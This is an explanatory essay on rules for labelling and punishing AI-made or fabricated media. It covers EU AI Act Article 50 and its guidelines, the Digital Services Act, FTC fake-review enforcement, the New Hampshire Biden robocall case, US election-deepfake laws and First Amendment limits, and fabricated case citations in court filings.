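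Meta had changed the wording to "AI info" by early July 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Instagram swaps ‘Made with AI’ label to ‘AI info’* (2024). Users could click on the label to find out whether AI had generated the picture or only retouched it. The new label no longer misdescribed the photographer's work, but people who don't click learn very little from it, because it can appear on both a fabricated picture of a coup and a retouched photo of a flood.

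More detailed labels might help. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants considered more detailed labels more transparent, but the detail did not change how they engaged with the images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that researchers know less about how to link a disclosure to the parts of an image that AI altered. In the flood photograph, such a label would show viewers that AI had altered a patch of sky but not the water.

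A label can accurately describe how an image was made without revealing that its content is fabricated. One picture in the German experiment was a real photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg, altered so that her sign carried an obscene slogan against Israel instead of "Free Palestine". Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been ordinary photo editing, in which case the label "Misleading" would have been accurate but "AI-generated" would not.

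Meta's method also put the burden on the wrong people. Anyone can strip out the AI record by taking a screenshot of the picture. An honest photographer will leave the record in place and get the label, while a propagandist can remove it and may gain a little credibility from having no label.

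## The EU's Article 50 and how it combines the two targets

If the photographer who covered the flood worked in the European Union, she could use AI to remove a speck of dust from the sky without having to label the picture. The European Commission lists removing dust spots as a standard edit in its guidelines on Article 50, the part of the AI Act that deals with disclosure. If she used AI to add the floodwater and sold the picture as news, she would have to disclose that AI had altered it.

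Article 50(1) requires chatbots to identify themselves. Under Article 50(2), providers must put a hidden mark on everything their AI systems produce. Under Article 50(4), deployers must put a visible label on deep fakes and on some published text. The hidden mark depends only on AI authorship, while the visible label is required only if an AI-made picture or recording also falsely appears real, or if no human has checked an AI-written text. Either way, the audience learns only that AI was involved.

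### Marks for machines to read

Article 50(2) requires companies that supply AI software to mark the audio, images, video and text it generates, whether or not the content is true. The rule covers both an accurate summary of a council meeting and a video of an invented coup. In one of the Commission's examples, a family that makes a Christmas card with AI does not have to label it, but the company that supplied the software has to mark the picture.

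Providers can hide a watermark in the content, attach a record to the file, or keep logs to compare later with a suspect picture. As far as is technically feasible, their methods must let people tell AI content from other content, work reliably in normal conditions, survive alterations and deliberate attacks, and work with other companies' systems. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that no single technique can currently do all of this. The voluntary Code of Practice therefore encourages providers to combine several.

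Providers need not mark the results of standard editing or of changes that leave the meaning largely intact. The Commission's examples include spelling corrections, translations and transcripts of conversations. They must mark summaries, and also rewrites that change a text's style or meaning. If software transcribed a planning committee's meeting and then drafted the minutes, its provider would have to mark the minutes but not the transcript. Providers do not have to mark source code.

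The mark records how someone made the content but does not identify its creator. The Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose, because of data protection law. If a drug company used a chatbot to write a review article, a detector could therefore reveal the use of a chatbot but not the company's involvement.

In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that most people will learn nothing from these marks. She calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of someone who receives a marked image in a group chat and sees nothing unusual. The Commission responds that providers must also give people a way to check content and get a result they can understand. The Act requires this information by "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment somebody decides to check. The protection therefore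 starts only once a person is suspicious, so it usually misses the victims of a good fake.

The marks may be more useful to platforms, which could read them and show a visible label automatically. But a platform that only hosts other people's content has no duties under Article 50, and the Commission can merely encourage it to preserve the marks.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. According to Ball, this extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators that people used last summer. Some providers announced their plans earlier, including Anthropic, which set out in August how it would mark text written by its chatbot Claude (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Deployers got no extra time to introduce visible labels, though they need not label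 deep fakes they made before August.

### When a picture or recording is a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission's guidelines split this definition into four criteria, all of which must be met.

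The content must closely resemble its subject but need not be identical to it. An AI image of two real footballers outside what looks like a stadium qualifies, but a cartoon of a historical event does not.

The subject must be "existing", which the Commission's guidelines interpret broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. An AI video of an invented official confessing to an invented bribe would therefore count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The broad reading makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since viewers can believe in an invented official as easily as in a real one. But it stretches the word, and the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice could give "existing" its ordinary meaning, which would exclude many invented people and events.

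The content must show a person, object, place, entity or event. This excludes very little, because "entities" covers animals and other living things, and "events" covers any realistic scene or situation.

Finally, the content must falsely appear to be authentic or truthful. The Commission considers content authentic if its source or the way it was made is what it seems to be, and truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Content that falsely appears to have either property meets the criterion, so a deep fake can be factually accurate. In one of the Commission's examples, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The avatar may describe the results accurately, but employees would wrongly think they were watching the chief executive.

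In practice, authenticity usually decides whether content counts as a deep fake. A photorealistic AI picture that people take for a photograph is inauthentic whether or not it shows something that happened. Truthfulness matters separately only when the audience already knows that AI made the content. For example, a museum might show visitors an openly AI-made video reconstruction of a battle in which the wrong side wins. The video may count as a deep fake because visitors expect the museum to get the history right. Yet they would learn nothing new from a label saying that AI made it, and would still leave with a false belief about who won.

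Deployers must label an AI picture that would mislead people even if they didn't mean to mislead anyone, whereas prosecutors enforcing California's 2018 bot law have to show an intent to mislead. Under the guidelines, content that wouldn't fool the average viewer may still need a label if it would fool children, older people or others who know little about AI and they are likely to see it.

Context can exempt content that would otherwise need a label. Moviegoers expect special effects, so a film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-made prairie needs no label, but a film with a fully AI-generated actor does. An advertiser can put a real car in front of an AI background without a label, but must label an AI image that makes the car look better than it is.

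### What the label leaves out

If a picture or recording is a deep fake, its deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. A hidden mark is not enough, because people must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools. A broadcaster may add that the event never happened, but the Act does not require this.

The Code of Practice offers deployers free icons to use as labels. Agence Europe lists one for deep fakes made with AI, one for content made entirely by AI and one for content that AI has partly altered. A viewer who knew the legal definition of a deep fake could infer from the first icon that something about the video was false, but not whether the falsehood lay in the event or only in how the video was made. Employees watching the avatar of their chief executive would see the same kind of notice as people watching the video of a coup in France.

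If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, deployers must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so satire that part of the audience might mistake for news needs the ordinary label. When content is both informative and creative, the stricter rule applies. Police need no label if the law authorizes them to use deep fakes to investigate crime. The Commission gives the example of an AI video "simulating events that never happened".

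The Act also does not require people who use AI in a purely personal capacity to label what they make. Garina, writing in June about a draft of the guidelines, thought that individuals might have to label deep fakes on matters of public interest if they spread them publicly. The final guidelines, however, exclude deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and post on social media. A person who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. The maker of the French coup video would therefore have had to label it only if the videos were a business, regardless of how many people watched it.

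Article 50 may not require anyone to label an image that becomes misleading later. If someone took the AI-generated picture of soldiers from the Republican ad about a second Biden term and posted it in Europe as news, they would not be a deployer, because they would not have used AI. Whoever made the original would not have to anticipate reposts outside the audience they could reasonably foresee.

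### Text that nobody checked

The definition of a deep fake does not cover text, so Article 50(4) has a separate rule for it. Deployers must label text that AI has written or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if a person has reviewed it and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The official wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not mention a false appearance among the conditions for labeling text.

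The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. A weather institute that automatically posts an AI-written storm warning must label it unless somebody has reviewed it. A newspaper that publishes an unreviewed AI summary of an article about a town council must label the summary, even if a journalist wrote the article. A fantasy novel does not need a label. A news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it doesn't need one either, because nobody has published it.

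To qualify for the exemption, the reviewer must know the subject and deliberately examine the substance of the text, including at least a check of its facts. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy, or asking another AI system to do the review is not enough. If AI substantively rewrites the text after an editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

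The exemption makes the label more informative than its wording suggests. Readers of a labeled article can infer that nobody with relevant knowledge checked it, or at least that nobody took responsibility for it. Readers also usually assume that AI did everything, which would be much closer to the truth for text labeled under the EU rule than for most newsroom articles. But readers would have to know about the exemption to draw the full inference, so "No person has checked this article" would be a clearer notice. It would be just as useful on an unchecked article by a human.

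Checking an article's facts does not reveal who chose them or why. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review. If a company like Wyeth's contractor used a chatbot today, its articles could therefore appear without an AI label, and readers would still not know about the sponsor.

The outcome is less clear when a publisher reviews an AI-written story, knows it is false and prints it anyway. Under the guidelines, the publisher would probably not qualify for the exemption from disclosure, because a fact check hardly counts if the publisher ignores the result. But the Act requires only "a process of human review", which the publisher might claim to have carried out. Even if the publisher lost that argument, it would only have to add a notice that AI wrote the story.

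### Six cases

The table applies Article 50(4) to six cases, on the assumption that a business or other professional body is responsible in every case except the letter.

| | Did AI make it? | Did the event happen? | Must it have a visible label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI summary of the news that nobody reviewed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News story that a reporter invented and wrote | No | No | No |
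| AI video, shown as news, of a riot that never happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same riot staged with actors and shown as news | No | No | No |
| AI avatar of a chief executive giving true results | Yes | The results are real, but the chief executive never recorded the speech | Yes |
| Private letter that AI wrote | Yes | Depends on the letter | No |

The labeled news summary informs its readers accurately, while the reporter's unlabeled invention leaves readers believing something false. Article 50 does not apply to the reporter, but a publisher's ordinary legal and professional obligations still do.

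The two videos of the riot are the clearest comparison because they could show the same scene and convince the same number of people that a riot had happened. Only the AI version needs a label. Its viewers would have to infer from the label that there may have been no riot, while viewers of the video made without AI might take the lack of a label as a small sign that the footage was real.

As with a president's speech, employees can rely on the avatar's message if the chief executive approved the script and answers for it. They are still wrong to think the chief executive took the trouble to speak to them, and some may care about that. If nobody in charge approved the script, the avatar is delivering an announcement the company never made, and employees would not learn this from the label.

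Article 50 does not require someone who sends a friend a condolence letter written by a chatbot to disclose that, because private correspondence is not published and the Act excludes purely personal use. Yet authorship often matters more to readers in a letter than in a news summary. The company that supplied the chatbot must still mark the text, so a widow who received such a letter could in principle check it with a detector. But a record attached to a file would be lost if her friend copied the words onto a card, and few people would want to check.

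### The wider rule for very large platforms

Another EU rule, Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies whether or not AI was used. The Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections. Article 35 lists measures they can take, and point (k) is to put prominent markings on images, audio and video that resemble existing people or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful.

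The Commission states in its guidelines that this measure covers content made with AI "or by any other tool". It would therefore cover the video of Rahul Gandhi with the missing "not" and the slowed-down speech by Kamala Harris, while Article 50 would apply to neither if the editors used no AI. The platform would not have to mention AI in its marking, so it could tell viewers of the Gandhi video that somebody had cut it or that he had said the opposite.

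The measure is one item on a list of ways to reduce risk, and platforms can choose others instead. It does not bind smaller platforms. It also does not cover text, such as the stories that Iranian operatives wrote with ChatGPT and attributed to invented reporters.

Even the broader rule might miss some fabricated events, because the image, recording or video must still be "generated or manipulated". The video of Rachael Maskell speaking at a rally was real, and only the claim that it was recent made it misleading. The crew in Malta who filmed actors in a false rescue arguably generated a video, but "generated or manipulated" more naturally describes something done to the footage than something done in front of the camera. The rule is therefore also a poor fit for a photographer who hires a crowd and stages a riot.

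A platform and a deployer can both have duties for the same post. If a company uploads a deep fake to a very large platform, the company must label it under the AI Act, and can use the platform's labeling tool to do so. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform has to consider the risks of spreading it.

### Arguments for and against the combination

The Commission defends Article 50 as a way to reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation on a large scale, and to protect people's trust in information generally.

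Requiring a notice about AI means that officials, like platforms, don't have to rule on political claims, which matters in a law that has to respect freedom of expression. A company knows whether it used AI but may not know whether every claim in a video is true. The requirement that content falsely appear authentic also keeps visible labels off cartoons and retouched photographs, which reduces the problem photographers had with Meta's label.

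Other laws can also deal with the falsehood itself. The Commission stresses that authorities should judge illegal content by the same standards whether or not it has a label, so labeling a video does not make it lawful. Rules on misleading advertising apply to an advertisement made with actors as much as to one made with AI. Article 50 therefore does not have to prevent every kind of deception. This argument is weaker for harmful but legal falsehoods, which may include some staged political videos.

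For some harms, the EU bans AI systems instead of relying on disclosure. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Labelling such an image as AI-made would do little for the person it shows. The maximum fine under the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum under Article 50.

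The strongest objection to combining the two targets is that the label becomes a poor guide to truth. On the platform described earlier, AI images illustrate 50 true posts and 150 false ones. If all the images look like photographs, their professional makers must label the 50 on true posts too, because those images also falsely appear to come from a camera. Three-quarters of the labeled posts would then be false. If the duty applied only to images that gave a false account of events, most of the 50 would lose their labels, and viewers would have much better reason to doubt whatever was labeled. Such a rule would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide what was true.

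That calculation also assumes that everyone obeys. A propagandist has good reason to omit the label, so honest posts may be a larger share of labeled posts than of all posts with AI images. Labels can make people doubt these honest posts, because in experiments labels on AI images reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the EU's badge only on a chatbot, so their results provide little evidence about deep fakes.

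Garina criticizes the rule's vague boundaries, which leave deployers to decide case by case where ordinary editing ends, what counts as satire and how to label an artistic work without spoiling it. The final guidelines contain many examples, but two careful companies could still reach different conclusions about the same advertisement. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, supports the new rules but doubts that they can deal with wider threats to European democracy, such as foreign interference and political division. Those threats don't depend on AI, so much of the problem would remain even with perfect compliance.

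### The Code, the guidelines and enforcement

Six independent experts wrote the Code of Practice after three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026. It found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

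By the end of July, about 190 organizations had signed the Code. On 18 November the European Commission listed 266, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance with the Act. Signatories benefit because authorities will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

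The guidelines took longer to become official. The Commission approved and published their content on 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only once they were formally adopted, which had to wait for translations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. During the first weeks of the new rules, companies therefore had to comply using guidance that was public but not yet formally in force.

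National market surveillance authorities, which also check that other products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office handles some cases, such as AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Breaking Article 50(2) or 50(4) carries the same maximum fine as failing to identify a chatbot, which is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

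It is too early to judge how well enforcement works. The duty to label is four months old, and the grace period for marking the output of older systems ended this week. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules.

Proving a violation may be the harder problem. To punish a missing label on a video, an authority has to establish that AI made or altered the video, and professional fact-checkers in the British study of disinformation often could not do that. Hidden marks should help if the deployer's system adds them and nobody has removed them. For text, the authority also has to find out whether a person reviewed the article. A newspaper may be able to produce an editor's notes, but a website that claims to have reviewed hundreds of AI articles a day will be harder to believe.

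## American rules on false claims and on AI use

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50. Many states have rules on AI-made election media, and some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Federal agencies mostly rely on older laws against deception, which apply whether or not the deception involved AI.

### Reviews by customers who never existed

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since October 2024, treats fake reviews the same whether a person or a chatbot writes them. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A manager who invents a satisfied customer breaks the rule even if he writes the review by hand, while a real customer who has a chatbot polish her notes does not.

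The FTC first proposed to ban any review by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would cover satire. The commissioners saw that it might also cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that companies use in social media marketing. They therefore limited the ban to material misrepresentation, so a company can use an invented spokesperson but cannot present her as a real customer.

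The rule also prohibits businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Some people asked the FTC to allow this if the reviewer disclosed the payment. The commissioners replied that many shoppers look only at the average star rating and would never see the disclosure. They added that some paid reviewers would praise a product they disliked, and wrote, "No disclosure can adequately cure a false review." Those shoppers would also miss an AI label on an invented review, and the label would not make the review true.

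Disclosure is enough when a review may be honest but its writer has an interest in the sale. A manager may review the company's own product if the review makes the connection clear. This tells readers about a possible motive, not about whether AI was used to write the review.

By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That month the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. The FTC also alleged that bots used fake profiles to post software-written comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. It brought both allegations under the same rule and did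 not need to establish which words a person had written. The FTC's final order required TruHeight and its two principals to pay $750,000 and also settled claims about the supplements.

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes a further complaint, against Premium Home Service, in which the government seeks civil penalties under the rule. The largest recent settlement involving reviews is Shein's. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the clothing retailer agreed in November to settle claims that it had misled shoppers about its reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. Shein did not admit liability.

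### The case against a review-writing tool

In September 2024 the FTC had tried to stop fake reviews at an earlier stage by filing a complaint against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for producing customer reviews. According to DLA Piper, the FTC alleged that the tool added material details the user had never supplied, and that one user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews.

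In December 2025, the FTC canceled the settlement on its own initiative, on the same day that it announced the ten warning letters. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners recognized three situations in which a supplier is responsible for its customers' deception. The supplier may have written the deceptive material itself, the product may be deceptive by nature, or the supplier may know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

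They decided that the complaint fitted none of these. It had not alleged that anyone posted a false review made with Rytr, or that the company knew of any. The tool could also be used honestly, to give a customer a first draft to edit. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had argued in his dissent in the original case that its reasoning would equally condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

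The comparison with pencils is weak because a pencil doesn't invent details, such as the movers being careful with the piano. A better reason for the decision is that there was no evidence anyone had published the reviews. But the decision also had a political cause, since the White House had told the FTC to look for past orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC can still pursue businesses that post invented reviews, though finding each one may be harder than stopping one tool that supplies many of them.

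The FTC has since proposed applying the law on deception to the way companies adjust their models. Its draft policy statement, reported in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, warns companies that altering or steering AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could deceive consumers. The hidden fact would be the steering, as it was when Grok kept bringing up South Africa.

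### The cloned voice in New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The message used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to save their votes for November. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that prosecutors alleged the message suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election. According to Fortune (2024), the calls appeared to come from the personal phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

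The calls could therefore mislead voters about who was speaking, who was calling and what would happen if they voted. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. Authorities used several laws against him and the phone company that carried the calls.

| Law | What it targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act (federal) | Falsifying the caller's number in order to cause harm | $6 million fine for Kramer |
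| Federal rules on verifying callers | Phone companies that vouch for numbers without proper checks | $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom |
| New Hampshire law on voter suppression | Deceiving people to keep them from voting | Jury acquitted Kramer |
| New Hampshire law on impersonating candidates | Posing as a candidate in a call | Jury acquitted Kramer |

All four would have applied in the same way to a recording by a skilled impressionist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, fined Kramer under the caller ID law in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), so the heaviest penalty depended on Sullivan's number, not Biden's voice. The FCC had first sought $2 million from Lingo, according to WBUR (2024). Lingo had said it played no part in producing the calls.

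The FCC also ruled in February 2024, after the calls, that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. That law does depend on the technology used, since it limits many calls with artificial or recorded voices even when everything in them is true. Its main purpose is to protect people from unwanted calls, which can be just as annoying when they are honest.

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the jury acquitted Kramer on every charge. Jurors do not have to explain a verdict. His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had refused to recognize it. They also pointed out that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in that primary. Kramer said he had meant the calls as a warning about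 AI.

This is some evidence for rules on AI use. Prosecutors who must prove suppression or impersonation can lose on details of the election or the wording. Proving that Kramer had used a cloned voice without a notice would have been much simpler, because he admitted it. Later in 2024, New Hampshire passed a law requiring disclosure on deceptive AI content in political advertising. Someone willing to falsify a phone number would probably ignore that requirement too, but would be easier to convict.

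### An old ban on campaign fraud

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes. One of its examples was a deepfake that made Paul Vallas, then running for mayor of Chicago, seem indifferent to killings by police.

The FEC voted on September 19, 2024 not to write new regulations. It instead adopted an interpretive rule on how the existing ban applies, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). In the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the FEC calls the ban "technology neutral" and lists AI-assisted media beside forged signatures, altered documents and false statements. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*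 (2024) notes that an interpretive rule is only guidance and does not bind campaigns.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, welcomed the focus on prohibited conduct instead of tools. When the FEC published a draft, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had accused the agency of avoiding the issue. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, he argued that the ban fits deepfakes exactly and that the FEC should say so in a binding rule.

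The bigger limit is that the old ban is narrow. It bars federal candidates and their agents from pretending to act for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent, and bars anyone from raising money by pretending to act for a candidate. The Vallas fake concerned a city election, so the ban would not have covered it. The ban would also not cover a fake of a Senate candidate made by an unconnected activist, unless the activist used it to collect donations. It might not cover a campaign that shows its rival in an invented scene in an advertisement under its own name, because the campaign is not obviously claiming to act for the rival. A technology-neutral rule applies whichever tool someone used, but it covers only the kinds of falsehood that legislators had in mind.

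### Election deepfakes and the right to lie

More than half of the states have tried to fill this gap with laws on AI-made or digitally altered election media. Most apply only when the media falsely shows someone doing or saying something, so they combine the two targets, much as the EU does. Florida's required notice states that AI helped to create the advertisement. Michigan's goes further and tells viewers that the media has been manipulated and "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur".

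These laws have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, for example by punishing falsehoods, and its power to make people speak, including by requiring labels.

The leading case on false claims is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served in the military, claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down. No opinion had a majority, but the largest group, of four justices, rejected the idea that false statements lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. Governments may still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie does a specific harm or wins a specific advantage. The four justices thought the usual remedy for a plain lie was for other people to tell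 the truth.

The FTC's rule on reviews is clearly consistent with this decision, since it covers commercial deception that costs buyers money. Lies in politics are harder to punish. Federal appeals courts struck down Minnesota's law against false campaign statements in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016, partly because such laws let officials and opponents use complaints as a weapon. But the Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. In the New Hampshire case, the false suggestion about voting in November was therefore much safer to penalize than a false story about Biden's record would have been.

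California tried to go further in 2024. In July, Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", published a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who maliciously spread digitally made or altered media that falsely portrayed a candidate in a harmful way near an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material when users reported it.

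*Kohls v. Bonta*, by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls, criticizes the legislature for removing an exception for satire from AB 2839 and requiring a label instead. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen, so by Kohls's account it would have covered his whole video. It would also have told viewers in advance that the video was a joke.

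A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 because he found that it was not tailored narrowly enough and that it forced people to speak. An invented scene could count as unlawful because it was likely to hurt a candidate's chances, but much legitimate criticism hurts them too. In August 2025, Mendez ruled against the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), granting judgment to Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs, who included the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

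Mendez also struck down AB 2655 that month, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. He did not base this ruling on free speech. A state law with a more careful definition of deception could still conflict with Section 230 if it put the duty on platforms.

The plaintiffs did not challenge a third 2024 law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose the use of AI in some advertisements. California therefore lost its ban on harmful fabrication but kept a rule that requires disclosing only that AI was involved.

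Minnesota made it a crime to share certain deepfakes near an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked a court to suspend the law, but the judge refused in January 2025. She reasoned that Kohls's labeled parodies fell outside the law, because nobody would reasonably take them for real, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. X challenged the same law in April 2025, and The Babylon Bee sued over a similar law in Hawaii that June.

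### Forcing people to add a label

Courts often treat a required label on commercial speech as less restrictive than a ban. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those possible costs. A state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome.

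The mattress shop that passes off its bot as a human is a natural case for this standard. A notice that the seller is a bot is factual, and in the 2019 experiment on sales calls, this information changed what customers did. A required warning that content "may mislead" would be harder to defend, because the speaker may sincerely disagree.

Outside commerce, the government usually has to meet a stricter test, and *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) shows why. Ohio defended its ban on anonymous campaign literature as a way to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court noted that Ohio already directly prohibited false statements in campaigns, and that nobody had suggested Margaret McIntyre's leaflets were false. The ban on anonymity applied to true and false leaflets alike. The justices also regarded an author's name as content that writers are normally free to leave out.

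A law that required an AI notice on every political leaflet would have the same defect, since it would burden accurate leaflets to catch false ones. The notice would intrude less on privacy because it wouldn't reveal the author's name. But a campaigner could still argue, as McIntyre did, that readers can judge the argument for themselves. The experiments on policy arguments support that position, because readers who learned that an AI had written a text mostly formed the same opinion as they would have otherwise.

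The state has a better case for regulating pictures and recordings, since viewers treat them as evidence. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld, by eight votes to one, rules that required certain political broadcasts to identify who was responsible for them. The Court has not ruled on notices that reveal the use of AI, so they have weaker legal support than notices that reveal the sponsor.

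### What a disclaimer costs the candidate

Notices can also lower voters' opinion of the candidate who obeys the rule. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed Americans advertisements from fictional candidates, some with the wording that Florida or Michigan requires and some without a notice. Viewers who saw a notice rated the candidate behind the advertisement as less trustworthy and less appealing. When the advertisement attacked an opponent, the notice hurt the attacker's ratings and did little to help the opponent's.

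A penalty is useful if it discourages candidates from inventing scenes about their rivals. But a viewer who is told only that an advertisement used AI may punish a candidate who used it to draw wheat fields in the background. Campaigns that disclose their use of AI then lose support, while a campaign that hides a fake does not. Designers who admit to using AI lose clients' trust in the same way. Michigan's wording is fairer in this respect because candidates would have to use it only on invented scenes.

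The effect would probably be smaller in a real race. The candidates were fictional, so viewers knew nothing else about them, whereas a longtime party supporter has many other reasons to trust or distrust the party's nominee. The experiment also could not show how voters would react after seeing such notices on hundreds of advertisements.

### Invented cases in court filings

In the Minnesota lawsuit, the state submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, to defend its deepfake law. The declaration cited articles that did not exist. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o to help with the draft and had overlooked the errors. The judge refused to consider his testimony.

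A citation to a nonexistent court decision meets the definition of a fabricated event because it presents as fact a ruling that no court made. It is usually not deception in the philosophical sense, since most of the lawyers believed the cases were real. But it still misleads the judge, and the other side has to pay someone to search for the decisions.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers representing a man who was suing the airline over a knee injury cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. He punished them for failing to check the decisions, and above all for continuing to defend the citations after the airline and the court could not find the cases. He applied a long-standing federal rule that requires whoever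 signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

Other judges responded with rules about AI. In Texas, Judge Brantley Starr ordered lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Many other judges issued their own orders, some requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered requiring a similar certificate but decided against it in 2024.

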